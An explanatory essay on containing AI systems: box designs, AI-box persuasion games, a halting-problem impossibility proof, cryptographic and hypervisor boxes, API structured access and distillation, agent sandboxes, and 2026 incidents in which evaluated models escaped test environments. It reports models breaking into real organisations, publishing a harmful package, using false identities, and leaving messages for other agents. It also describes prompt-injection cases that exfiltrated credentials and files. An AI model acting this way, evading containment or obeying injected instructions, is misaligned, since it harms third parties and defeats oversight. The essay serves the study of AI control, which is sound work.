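An AI box needs several layers, each a different kind of barrier, so that a single flaw does not open the whole container. The AI meets each barrier only after breaking through the last, which gives developers a chance to notice and shut it down. Medium systems add layers to light ones, and heavy systems add more, so protection and cost increase together. Turchin (2021) combined more than 50 measures in a plan based on safety engineering at nuclear power plants. He thought that they might contain an AI of roughly human ability but not a superintelligence.

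In the table, "yes" means that the requirement is hard to meet without the assumption.

| Requirement | One place | One copy | Few and known channels | One operator | Containment before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Isolation | Yes, up to a data centre | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control of information | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable staff | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
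| Tripwires | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Several layers | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |

Extra copies are acceptable in principle if each one is in a container. Having a single operator matters far more than having a single copy, because someone has to choose the container, pay for it and impose it on everyone who works with the AI. When a company offers its AI to the public, the staffing requirement is the first to be broken.

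### The AI-box games

Careful screening helps only if a well-chosen guard can keep refusing to release the AI. Yudkowsky tested this by playing the AI in text conversations, with a volunteer as the guard. The guards released him in his first two games, in 2002, and in one of three later games played for higher stakes.

Justin Corwin later ran 26 similar games. According to Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky's guards approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, while Corwin approached his guards and set no time limit. Some guards in these experiments refused to release the AI.

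Yudkowsky's five games are too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if his guards had been a random sample of the public, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. The guards were volunteers who were curious about the game and knew that nothing dangerous would happen if they opened the box.

Yudkowsky has not published the conversations from his AI-box experiments, so other people can't tell whether the arguments he won with would work on a real guard or only in a game. Yampolskiy called the experiments unscientific and said they were designed to show that confinement is impossible.

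If the players reported their results honestly, the games show that one person can sometimes talk another into opening an imaginary box using only text. A more persuasive AI would presumably do at least as well against the same guards. But the games provide little evidence about trained staff, or about a box that several people must agree to open. Babcock and colleagues noted that nobody had yet explored countermeasures, or the ways an AI might get someone to open the box by accident.

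### Is containment mathematically impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment is impossible, whoever the guards are. They built on Turing's 1936 proof about what is now called the halting problem. Although some programs are easy to predict, Turing proved that no general method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

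Their proof begins by supposing that a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), exists. For any program R and input D, it finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.

Now take any program T with input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, and then, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms people. Running T harms nobody, because T is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if T stops, and never gets to the harmful step if T runs forever. In symbols:

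Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true if and only if T halts on I

So anyone with the checker could solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine "containable" if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy has to determine whether a program will cause harm, and no single strategy can do that for every program.

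The proof covers all programs at once, so it does not show that a particular system can't be confined. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI, but he accepts that they can verify and fully control a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe.

Their definition of containment also demands too much, because it requires the controller to allow every harmless action. A real guard can block some harmless actions to be safe. An operator who stops every program after an hour doesn't need to know which ones would have stopped on their own. A box with no way of acting on the outside world would contain HaltHarm as well as it contains any other program. In 1973, Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, and he accepted that some would no longer work under confinement.

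Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of superintelligence. To help with epidemics or climate change, it would need detailed information about the world and freedom to run any computation. That may be right, but it is a practical claim about usefulness, like Chalmers's, and does not follow from the proof. They also accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that people could make very small but never zero.

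Their result does count against the plan to keep an AI boxed until a perfect test, one that works on any program, shows that it is safe to release. The proof uses none of the five assumptions, so it applies equally to a hosted model and a sealed computer.

### A box made of encryption

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a box that depends much less on where the AI is. The box uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

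A simple version works for addition. Suppose someone wants a stranger's computer to add 5 and 7 without revealing either number. They choose two secret numbers, 31 and 58, add one to each, and send 36 and 65. The computer returns the total, 101. The sender subtracts both secret numbers and gets the answer:

101 − 31 − 58 = 12

Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, can handle multiplication as well. Addition and multiplication together are enough for any computation, including running an AI. The operators encrypt the AI's program, memory and inputs, and keep the key on a separate machine. The computer that runs the AI works only with numbers that look random. It can carry out the same operations in the same order whatever the AI is computing, so the AI can't send a signal by changing its speed or its use of the disk. This deals with timing channels of the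 kind Lampson described, including any that nobody has identified.

The keyholder still has to decrypt an answer, and a long answer may be persuasive, so this design also needs a limit on output, such as Yampolskiy's. Encryption makes monitoring harder too, because people can't look for warning signs in the AI's reasoning without decrypting it.

It is also extremely slow, and Babcock and colleagues class it as heavy containment. If encryption made Kimi K3 a thousand times slower, the two servers in Lambda's test would together produce about one token every three seconds across all 32 requests.

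Encrypted copies of the AI in Christiano's box could run in several data centres, even on rented machines, so the box does not require a single copy or location. The box still needs one known output channel and one trusted keyholder, and the operators have to encrypt the AI before anyone can run an unencrypted copy.

### A hypervisor for the data centre

Many boxing proposals leave out the engineering. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) describes many different superintelligences, each in its own box, checking one another's safety proofs. The plan doesn't depend on there being only one copy of an AI, but it assumes secure boxes without explaining how to build one.

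*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes the machinery in much more detail. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a system that runs other software and controls its access to the hardware. It is designed for an ordinary hosted service that runs several copies of a model. People are already using the model, which may study its surroundings to find a way out.

On a normal processor, a hypervisor and the software it supervises can share the same cores, the parts of the chip that carry out instructions. Both leave traces in shared memory caches, which creates covert channels. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores and separate memory. The hypervisor can pause the model, inspect its memory or turn off its cores, but the model has no direct connection to the hypervisor's memory.

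To use a network, a disk or a graphics chip, the model has to put a request in a small area of shared memory. The hypervisor checks the request and, if it is reasonable, carries it out. The model can't add new program code to its cores' memory while it is running. These measures solve part of the problem with graphics chips that Babcock and colleagues had left open, but require specially made processors.

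Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. The model uses its permitted connections as normal.
2. The hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or records more of its activity.
3. The hypervisor cuts all the model's connections but keeps its cores powered so that people can examine it.
4. The system turns off all the cores and disconnects the cables in a way that people can reverse.
5. The system damages the cables, so that someone has to replace them.
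6. The system destroys the equipment, for example by fire or flooding.

Seven administrators oversee these levels. Five must agree to relax the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. The system also goes offline automatically if the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact.

The vote is meant to protect against manipulation, and it does so much better when each administrator is already hard to persuade. If an AI had a 60% chance of persuading each of them, the release rate in Yudkowsky's five games, and each decided independently, it would win at least five votes about 42% of the time. If its chance with each person were 20%, that would fall to about 0.5%. The vote helps less if the same argument works on all of them.

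Mickens and colleagues leave open a central problem, how to recognise that a model is misbehaving. Guillotine gives a detector plenty of information and acts on its output, but someone else has to supply a detector that works. Mickens and colleagues also require Guillotine hypervisors to refuse to connect to each other, to stop AIs from cooperating to improve themselves. Taken literally, this rule would prevent one copy of a large model from running across two servers, as Kimi K3 did in Lambda's test, unless a single hypervisor covered both.

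Guillotine allows for many copies and public use, but every copy must be in a data centre that its administrators control, and every connection must pass through the hypervisor. Flooding one site would not affect a copy at another. Mickens and colleagues want the law to require potentially dangerous models to run on such systems, with inspectors visiting the sites to check the equipment. They would also reduce the legal liability of companies that comply, because a model costs more to run under Guillotine and could run on ordinary servers without it.

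## Does access through an API work as a box?

A provider can separate a model from its users without anything like Guillotine. The weights stay on the provider's ordinary servers, and users can only exchange messages with the model through the API. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured access* that developers should release potentially harmful models this way.

In Shevlane's account, a file of weights is both information and a tool, and someone who publishes the file gives away both. An API lets people use the tool, within limits, without giving them the file. Shevlane doubted that publishing only part of the information would work. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Users could run the chatbot only if they found substitute code online, and then they had all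 of it. People can also share information once they have it, and the publisher can't take it back.

Structured access needs controls on use, such as rules about who may use the model and for what. It also needs controls on modifying and reproducing the model, because someone who can retrain it or build a similar one can avoid the rules. Shevlane's main example, in a chapter published in January 2022, was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords with it, banned spam, and judged uses such as writing social media posts case by case. It also discouraged developers from building open-ended chatbots on the model. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public ten months after the chapter appeared.

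A provider that keeps the weights has several means of control, each with a gap.

| What the provider keeps | What it allows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Users can't retrain the model freely or run it without safeguards | Users can train another model on its answers |
| Logs | The provider can look for misuse and trace it to an account | The account may be under a false name |
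| Filters | The provider can block dangerous requests and answers | The same request may come from an attacker or a defender |
| Rate limits | Each account can extract only so much | One organisation can open thousands of accounts |
| Power to cut off a user | Misuse from that account stops | The user may return under another name |
| Power to withdraw a version | Everyone loses access to a harmful capability at once | Answers already sent stay with the people who received them |

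Under structured access, a model can run in many places and in many copies, provided that the provider controls every machine that holds the weights. Some of the containment can also wait until after people start using the model, since the provider can tighten a filter later. But structured access still depends on a single operator and on the API being the only way in and out. Providers weaken both conditions when they sell access through other companies' cloud platforms.

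Shevlane was mostly concerned with people misusing a model, whereas the designers of AI boxes worried about what the AI itself might do. An API is much better suited to Shevlane's problem, because it withholds the weights from users but exists to deliver the model's output to them.

### How much gets out

An oracle would talk to only a few guards, but hosted models have more than a billion users, and nobody screens most of those users for resistance to persuasion.

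The answers are also much longer than a cautious box would allow. A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, often of between 100,000 and 200,000 entries. If there are 131,072 entries, one token can carry up to 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. A reply of 1,000 tokens can therefore carry up to:

1,000 × 17 = 17,000 bits

This is 850 times as much as 20 yes-or-no answers. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, though, so a readable reply carries less. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter. A thousand tokens are about 4,000 characters, so they carry about 4,000 bits, still 200 times as much as the 20 answers. The number of possible messages has about 1,200 digits for 4,000 bits, compared with seven digits for 20 bits.

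Yampolskiy wanted experts to review each question before the AI answered it. A programmer may run code from a hosted model within a minute of receiving it, and agent software may carry out the model's command before anyone reads it. A provider could not narrow the channel between model and user to a few bits without making the product useless, so it has to rely on filters that inspect what passes through.

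### Copying a model through its answers

Long answers also let a competitor copy part of a model's behaviour without obtaining its weights. The competitor can do this by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

The copier sends the teacher a large number of prompts and saves the replies. It then trains the student to predict those replies one token at a time, with a penalty for each token that depends on how likely the student thought it was:

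penalty = −log₂(probability)

The penalty is three bits if the student gave the teacher's actual next token a probability of 1/8, and one bit if it gave that token a probability of 1/2. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the total penalty, so the student gradually answers more like the teacher. *SODA* (2026), a paper on improving this method, describes it as the dominant approach when the copier can see only the teacher's text.

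In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible next token. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, points out that the APIs of the leading hosted models don't reveal enough for this. Someone copying a model through an API sees which token it chose but not how probable the alternatives were.

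*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports that this training brought the answers of student models from two families closer in meaning to their teachers' answers. Programs trained to distinguish student from teacher became less accurate but could still often tell them apart.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models to help build R1, which DeepSeek released in early 2025. A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much more detail about campaigns against Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax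 redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. OpenAI later found that about 4,000 users had sent 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days in July 2026, an average of four each (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Shevlane had suggested quotas as a check on model copying, but a quota low enough to stop someone who sends four prompts would make the service unusable, so the provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together.

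OpenAI encrypts its model's reasoning to hide it from users, but users got around this barrier by making the model reproduce the hidden text. By 28 July OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users and stopped the campaign. It banned the accounts, fixed the flaw, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its monitoring. It blamed people working for Moonshot AI for a core part of the activity, but published no technical evidence for this.

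How much these campaigns contributed to the Chinese models is disputed. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They wrote that Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, though neither was publicly available until later in 2025.

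Lambert, writing in February, thought the effect was real but not crucial. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For MiniMax and Moonshot AI together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one training dataset of this kind for the open model Olmo 3. But training on a teacher model's output sometimes makes the student model worse. The best models also need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts.

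Better defences may help settle the question. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new measures have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the measures as limits on access to Claude's reasoning. If the cut lasts and Chinese models keep pace anyway, Lambert's view will look stronger than the agencies'. But a 90% cut to Lambert's estimate for February would still leave 15 to 40 billion tokens, about as much as the Olmo 3 dataset.

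### What the copy lacks

A student model does not inherit the provider's filters, logs or account checks, because these are separate software on the provider's servers. It may learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data includes refusals, but the copier can leave those out. Anthropic's main safety argument against distillation is that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object, since the student may compete with Claude at a lower price. The safety argument is strongest when a company publishes the student's weights, because nobody can then withdraw them.

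Providers have limited legal recourse against distillation. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers it very unlikely to count as trade secret theft under current American law. Distillation often breaks a provider's terms of service, but the provider would have a stronger claim if someone used false identities or other tricks to get around access limits.

The agencies advised providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the data is worth less. That could harm honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects, and they might never find out. Anthropic had already faced a similar problem in June, when Fortune (2026) reported criticism of the company for quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic explained that hidden safeguards had been quicker to release because people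 can't probe them so easily. It called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to tell users whenever a weaker model answered.

### A short list of users

Anthropic came closer to the old idea of a few trusted guards when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic withheld it from the public. Through *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations were to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

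*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares this to 2019, when OpenAI promoted its worries about GPT-2 while holding back the full model. But OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2 as files, whereas Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview and let its partners use the full model. Shevlane did not count OpenAI's approach as structured access, because a model's size is a crude way to control its use and nothing stopped people from modifying the files.

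The restriction was always going to be temporary, since Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar abilities before long, including some less committed to safety. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. That month, nine weeks after the first announcement, it also released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with filters on dangerous requests. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by the first announcement, so even a short delay helped organisations that could repair theirs in time. A company outside the programme had to wait for its suppliers to make the repairs.

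### When the filter stops the defenders

Filters on a public model cause a different difficulty, because they screen requests mainly by content. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion by AI agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team tried to use leading models behind commercial APIs to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models the team tried to use as Claude Opus and Fable.

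The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware, so the stolen passwords and other sensitive material in the log never left Hugging Face's machines. The team finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Anthropic has accused Z.ai, which it calls Zhipu, of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If GLM-5.2 was trained on data distilled from those models, the defenders were using abilities copied from models whose filters had blocked their requests.

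Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The filters worked as intended but could not confirm who was asking. Project Glasswing instead checked organisations first and then allowed them to do sensitive work. Shevlane's structured access includes both methods, with different levels of access for different kinds of user. A provider could therefore verify security teams in advance and relax the filters for them.

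Diana Kelley, a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, said that no leading provider offered incident responders such a route. Even a good route might be too slow for a team that applied during an attack. SANS, a security training organisation, advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need it and not to count on an exception. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to do this at short notice, but a hospital or a small business may not.

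### Who decides who gets in

The provider holds the weights, so it also decides who may use them. All 11 of the outside launch partners for Glasswing are headquartered in the United States. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, so a competitor left off the list would have been at a disadvantage. Researchers may depend on the same decisions. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that access programmes could deepen inequalities between research institutions, and recommends common rules for granting access.

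Shevlane accepted that structured access could concentrate power, but he doubted that publishing the weights would spread it evenly. Publication lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. The people who gain most may already be powerful. For example, an employer can use AI to monitor employees, who can't do the same to the employer. A provider that keeps the weights can at least refuse to serve a government that wants the model for political repression.

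He proposed taking some of the decisions away from the developer. Governments could set standards for who gets access to what, or an independent organisation could host models from many developers and apply the same rules to all of them. Anthropic selected the members of Project Glasswing itself. Outside rules would be fairer to the organisations it left out, but they would take longer to agree on, and the restricted access lasted only nine weeks.

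The case for gated access is strongest when a model is clearly ahead of anything people can download and its users need time to repair what it can break. The case weakens as open-weight models catch up, because attackers can use those instead, while the provider's filters still slow down defenders who have nothing else ready.

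## What remains of the box when a model uses tools and the internet?

The filters on a public API check messages between a model and its users. An agent also sends commands to files, accounts and websites, and it could do little for its users without this access. A box around an agent therefore needs openings, and its builders have to decide what may pass through each one.

The box also encloses less than the early writers imagined. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published the software it uses to isolate agents. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which the model and a controlling program both run outside the sandbox, and the program sends the model's commands into the sandbox to run. This sandbox encloses only the model's actions, whereas Yudkowsky's Person1 wanted to seal up the AI itself.

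AISI sorts isolation into three kinds. Tooling isolation limits the tools a model can use, host isolation protects the computer that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls which other systems the model can contact. A sandbox can provide strong isolation of one kind and little or none of another, which became important in AISI's own tests a year later.

### What each barrier stops

The lightest common barrier is a process sandbox. The operating system runs a program as usual but refuses some of its requests, such as opening a private file or connecting to an unknown server. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the manual for Claude Code, describes such a sandbox for the commands that the agent runs. Because these commands still use the real computer's operating system, the sandbox starts quickly, but a flaw in that system may let them escape the sandbox.

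Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox must limit access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out a programmer's SSH keys, files that give access to other machines. If its file access were unrestricted instead, it could alter the computer to escape the sandbox and then use the network.

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system. An agent that took complete control of the virtual machine would still have to get through the hypervisor that runs it. AISI's toolkit provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. But a virtual machine can't protect anything that people deliberately connect to it. The agent can damage files in a shared folder or send them out through a permitted connection.

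An egress control is usually an allowlist, a list of the internet domains the agent may contact. It applies no matter who is trying to send data out. In February 2026 a researcher testing Anthropic's defences emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code that included, among routine steps, sending the employee's cloud login details to an outside address. Claude sent the details in 24 of 25 trials. Training and classifiers failed because they depend on what the user wants, and the user had entered the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would have stopped the attack.

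A scoped credential is a password or token that works only for a particular job. InfoQ (2025) describes one that the web version of Claude Code uses with git, a program that records changes to code. The agent presents the credential to a proxy, a program between the sandbox and the outside service. The proxy checks the credential and the request and sends the agent's changes only to one agreed branch, a separate version of the project. A hijacked agent could still damage that branch, but it couldn't use the credential to alter the others.

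### Three designs for three kinds of user

Anthropic combined these barriers differently in its three main agent products. The temporary container behind claude.ai exposes users to the least risk because none of the agent's code runs on their machines, but the agent also can't reach files there. Anthropic mainly had to protect its own servers and keep customers separate, much as Lampson had to on the shared computers of 1973.

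Claude Code has to work on the programmer's own files. At first it could read them freely but asked before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because programmers can read a command and judge the risk, but within weeks they were paying less attention. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network unless the user allows it.

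Users' 93% approval rate and the sandbox's 84% cut in requests do not measure safety directly. Approving 93% of requests would be sensible if 93% of them were harmless. A user who had been getting 100 requests a day would now get 16, and might or might not examine them more carefully. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as beginners, but interrupted the agent more often. They had switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, which takes attention and enough skill to recognise it.

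Anthropic has since added a mode in which a second model approves or blocks commands. The second model catches about 83% of actions that go further than the user wanted. Because it misses the rest, Anthropic treats it as one layer inside a sandbox.

The approval system also started too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let a downloaded project run code before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

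Anthropic did not expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to judge commands before they ran, so it gave Cowork's virtual machine a fixed boundary that is always on. Cowork can open a shared folder as read-only, as read and write, or as read and write without deletion. Passwords stay on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's login.

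Babcock and colleagues wanted carefully screened and trained guards for their container, but Cowork's designers assumed that the user could not act as a guard at all. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox can still exempt a command from it, so a tired user or a persuasive piece of text may cause a command to run outside the sandbox. Nothing in Cowork's original design was authorized to make such an exception.

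### What an approved address allows

Cowork's virtual machine still let files out, although its isolation was never broken. Someone outside Anthropic reported that hidden instructions in a shared file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The egress control failed to prevent this because it checked only where traffic was going, and it had to allow traffic to Anthropic's API for the product to work.

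Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could contact. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves every function there. For example, an administrator who approves a file-sharing site so that an agent can download a report may also be allowing it to upload a folder and publish it to strangers. Ten domains with 50 functions each would give an agent 500 functions, and the domains' owners could add more without anyone changing the list.

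Anthropic's fix resembled Lampson's answer to a bill that could leak information, which was to let the customer control what the bill contained. Anthropic put a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to the API only if it carries that machine's session token, so requests using an attacker's account no longer get through. Anthropic could not make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer.

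The virtual machine also kept companies' security staff from seeing what the agent was doing. Many companies that use Cowork run endpoint detection software, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. That software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what was happening inside it. Guillotine would let its administrators inspect a model's memory, but Cowork offers only event logs that a company can collect afterwards, which Anthropic accepts is not the same as live monitoring. A company that must be able to inspect all its computers might reasonably prefer a weaker barrier.

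### Security tests with an open connection

Testers measuring how well a model can attack computers switch off some of its safeguards, so they depend heavily on the sandbox. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations.

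The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security contractor, had built the environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was open and neither knew.

Network isolation had failed before any model tried to get past it. The models broke into real systems with basic techniques. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website shared the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded the target was real.

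Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Irregular's other customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website from Irregular's environment, and Semafor reported that Meta's models had also compromised outside organisations. Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

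AISI had a similar problem that month with a connection it had opened on purpose. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have, so it turned off the developers' filters on cyberattacks and allowed internet access, which it expected the agents to use to download tools. In 10 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorised. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

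| | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the testers assumed | Agents could reach only the simulation | Agents would use the internet only to get tools |
| What they told the agents | That there was no internet access | Which networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet |
| How they found out | Reviews of old transcripts, up to seven months later | An alert about outgoing data, within three days |

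AISI's host isolation held, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. But the agents found a way to cooperate outside the sandbox. One left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same task and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left there. Separate virtual machines can stop experiments on the same hardware from communicating, as Babcock and colleagues wanted, but agents with internet access can still leave messages for each other on a public website.

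### Configuration errors and capable models

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* mostly blames the set-up. The website with the fictional company's name lacked several common protections, so most leading models could easily break into it, and Irregular sees nothing notable in any one model's behaviour. It says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. In July Anthropic also considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. It still believes they would not have happened on a closed network.

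Irregular's explanation does not fit AISI's test, where the connection was open by choice. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) judged from AISI's prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. If he is right, AISI could have prevented much of the trouble by writing better rules.

But an open connection did not have the same effect with every model. Nine of AISI's ten problem runs involved Mythos 5, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol:

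- Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs, or 21%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs, or 3%
- The other five models: 0 of 44 runs

These numbers are small, and the runs were not independent, since some agents used what others had left behind. AISI had misconfigured some prompts, so that the agent believed it could not solve the task by permitted means, but unauthorised actions also occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this decision quickly enough as models became more capable. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* treats this as part of a wider control problem.

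In July Anthropic took the models' written reasoning as evidence that they believed they were in a simulation, but by September it had changed its diagnosis. After July it restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says a configuration error exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour.

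The two explanations concern different parts of the same risk:

expected damage = chance that the boundary is open × chance that the agent crosses it × damage it can do outside

The misunderstanding with Irregular affected the first term. The second depends largely on the model's tendencies, and the third on its abilities. A weak model with an open connection might find a real website but fail to do anything there. In Anthropic's incidents, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for Mythos 5 to open accounts, publish software and use the login details it collected.

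A more capable agent isn't necessarily more likely to cross the boundary. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The true rates are probably lower, because the test tries to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that it was a simulation. Better training seems to have helped, but a tester could not rely on an agent's restraint if it failed in about a third of runs.

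Capable agents also run in very large numbers. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who did 100 runs would have less than a 0.5% chance of seeing a bad run, while a company that did 100,000 should expect about four. So a configuration error that might never matter in a small laboratory is likely to cause an incident at that company's scale.

The set-up errors were ordinary, but the models made their consequences much worse. Such errors don't explain every incident that summer, because OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Irregular concedes that better use of existing safeguards may not be enough as models become stronger. Its explanation will be more convincing if stronger models complete many thousands of tests on verified, closed networks without escaping.

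### Which assumptions an agent breaks

A tool-using agent most clearly breaks the assumption that an AI has only a few, known channels to the outside world. Its owner can list the domains it may contact but can hardly list everything those domains allow it to do. The assumption that the AI is in one place fails even for an agent on a laptop, because the model that chooses its actions usually runs in a data centre.

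The assumption that one operator controls the whole system failed at Irregular. Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt, Irregular ran the environment as a contractor, and both were wrong about the network. Cowork divides control further, among Anthropic, the user, the employer's administrators and the companies that run remote connectors.

One agent can do useful work alone, so tool use alone does not contradict the assumption that there is only one copy. But internet access makes extra copies harder to contain, because one run can set up accounts for the next one to use. A tester who examined each of AISI's sandboxes separately would have missed this link between runs.

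Containment before use holds up best, because a developer can still build the sandbox and choose its openings before the agent starts. But developers use pre-release tests to learn how much containment a model needs, and Anthropic's incidents occurred in such tests, much as Babcock and colleagues had feared.

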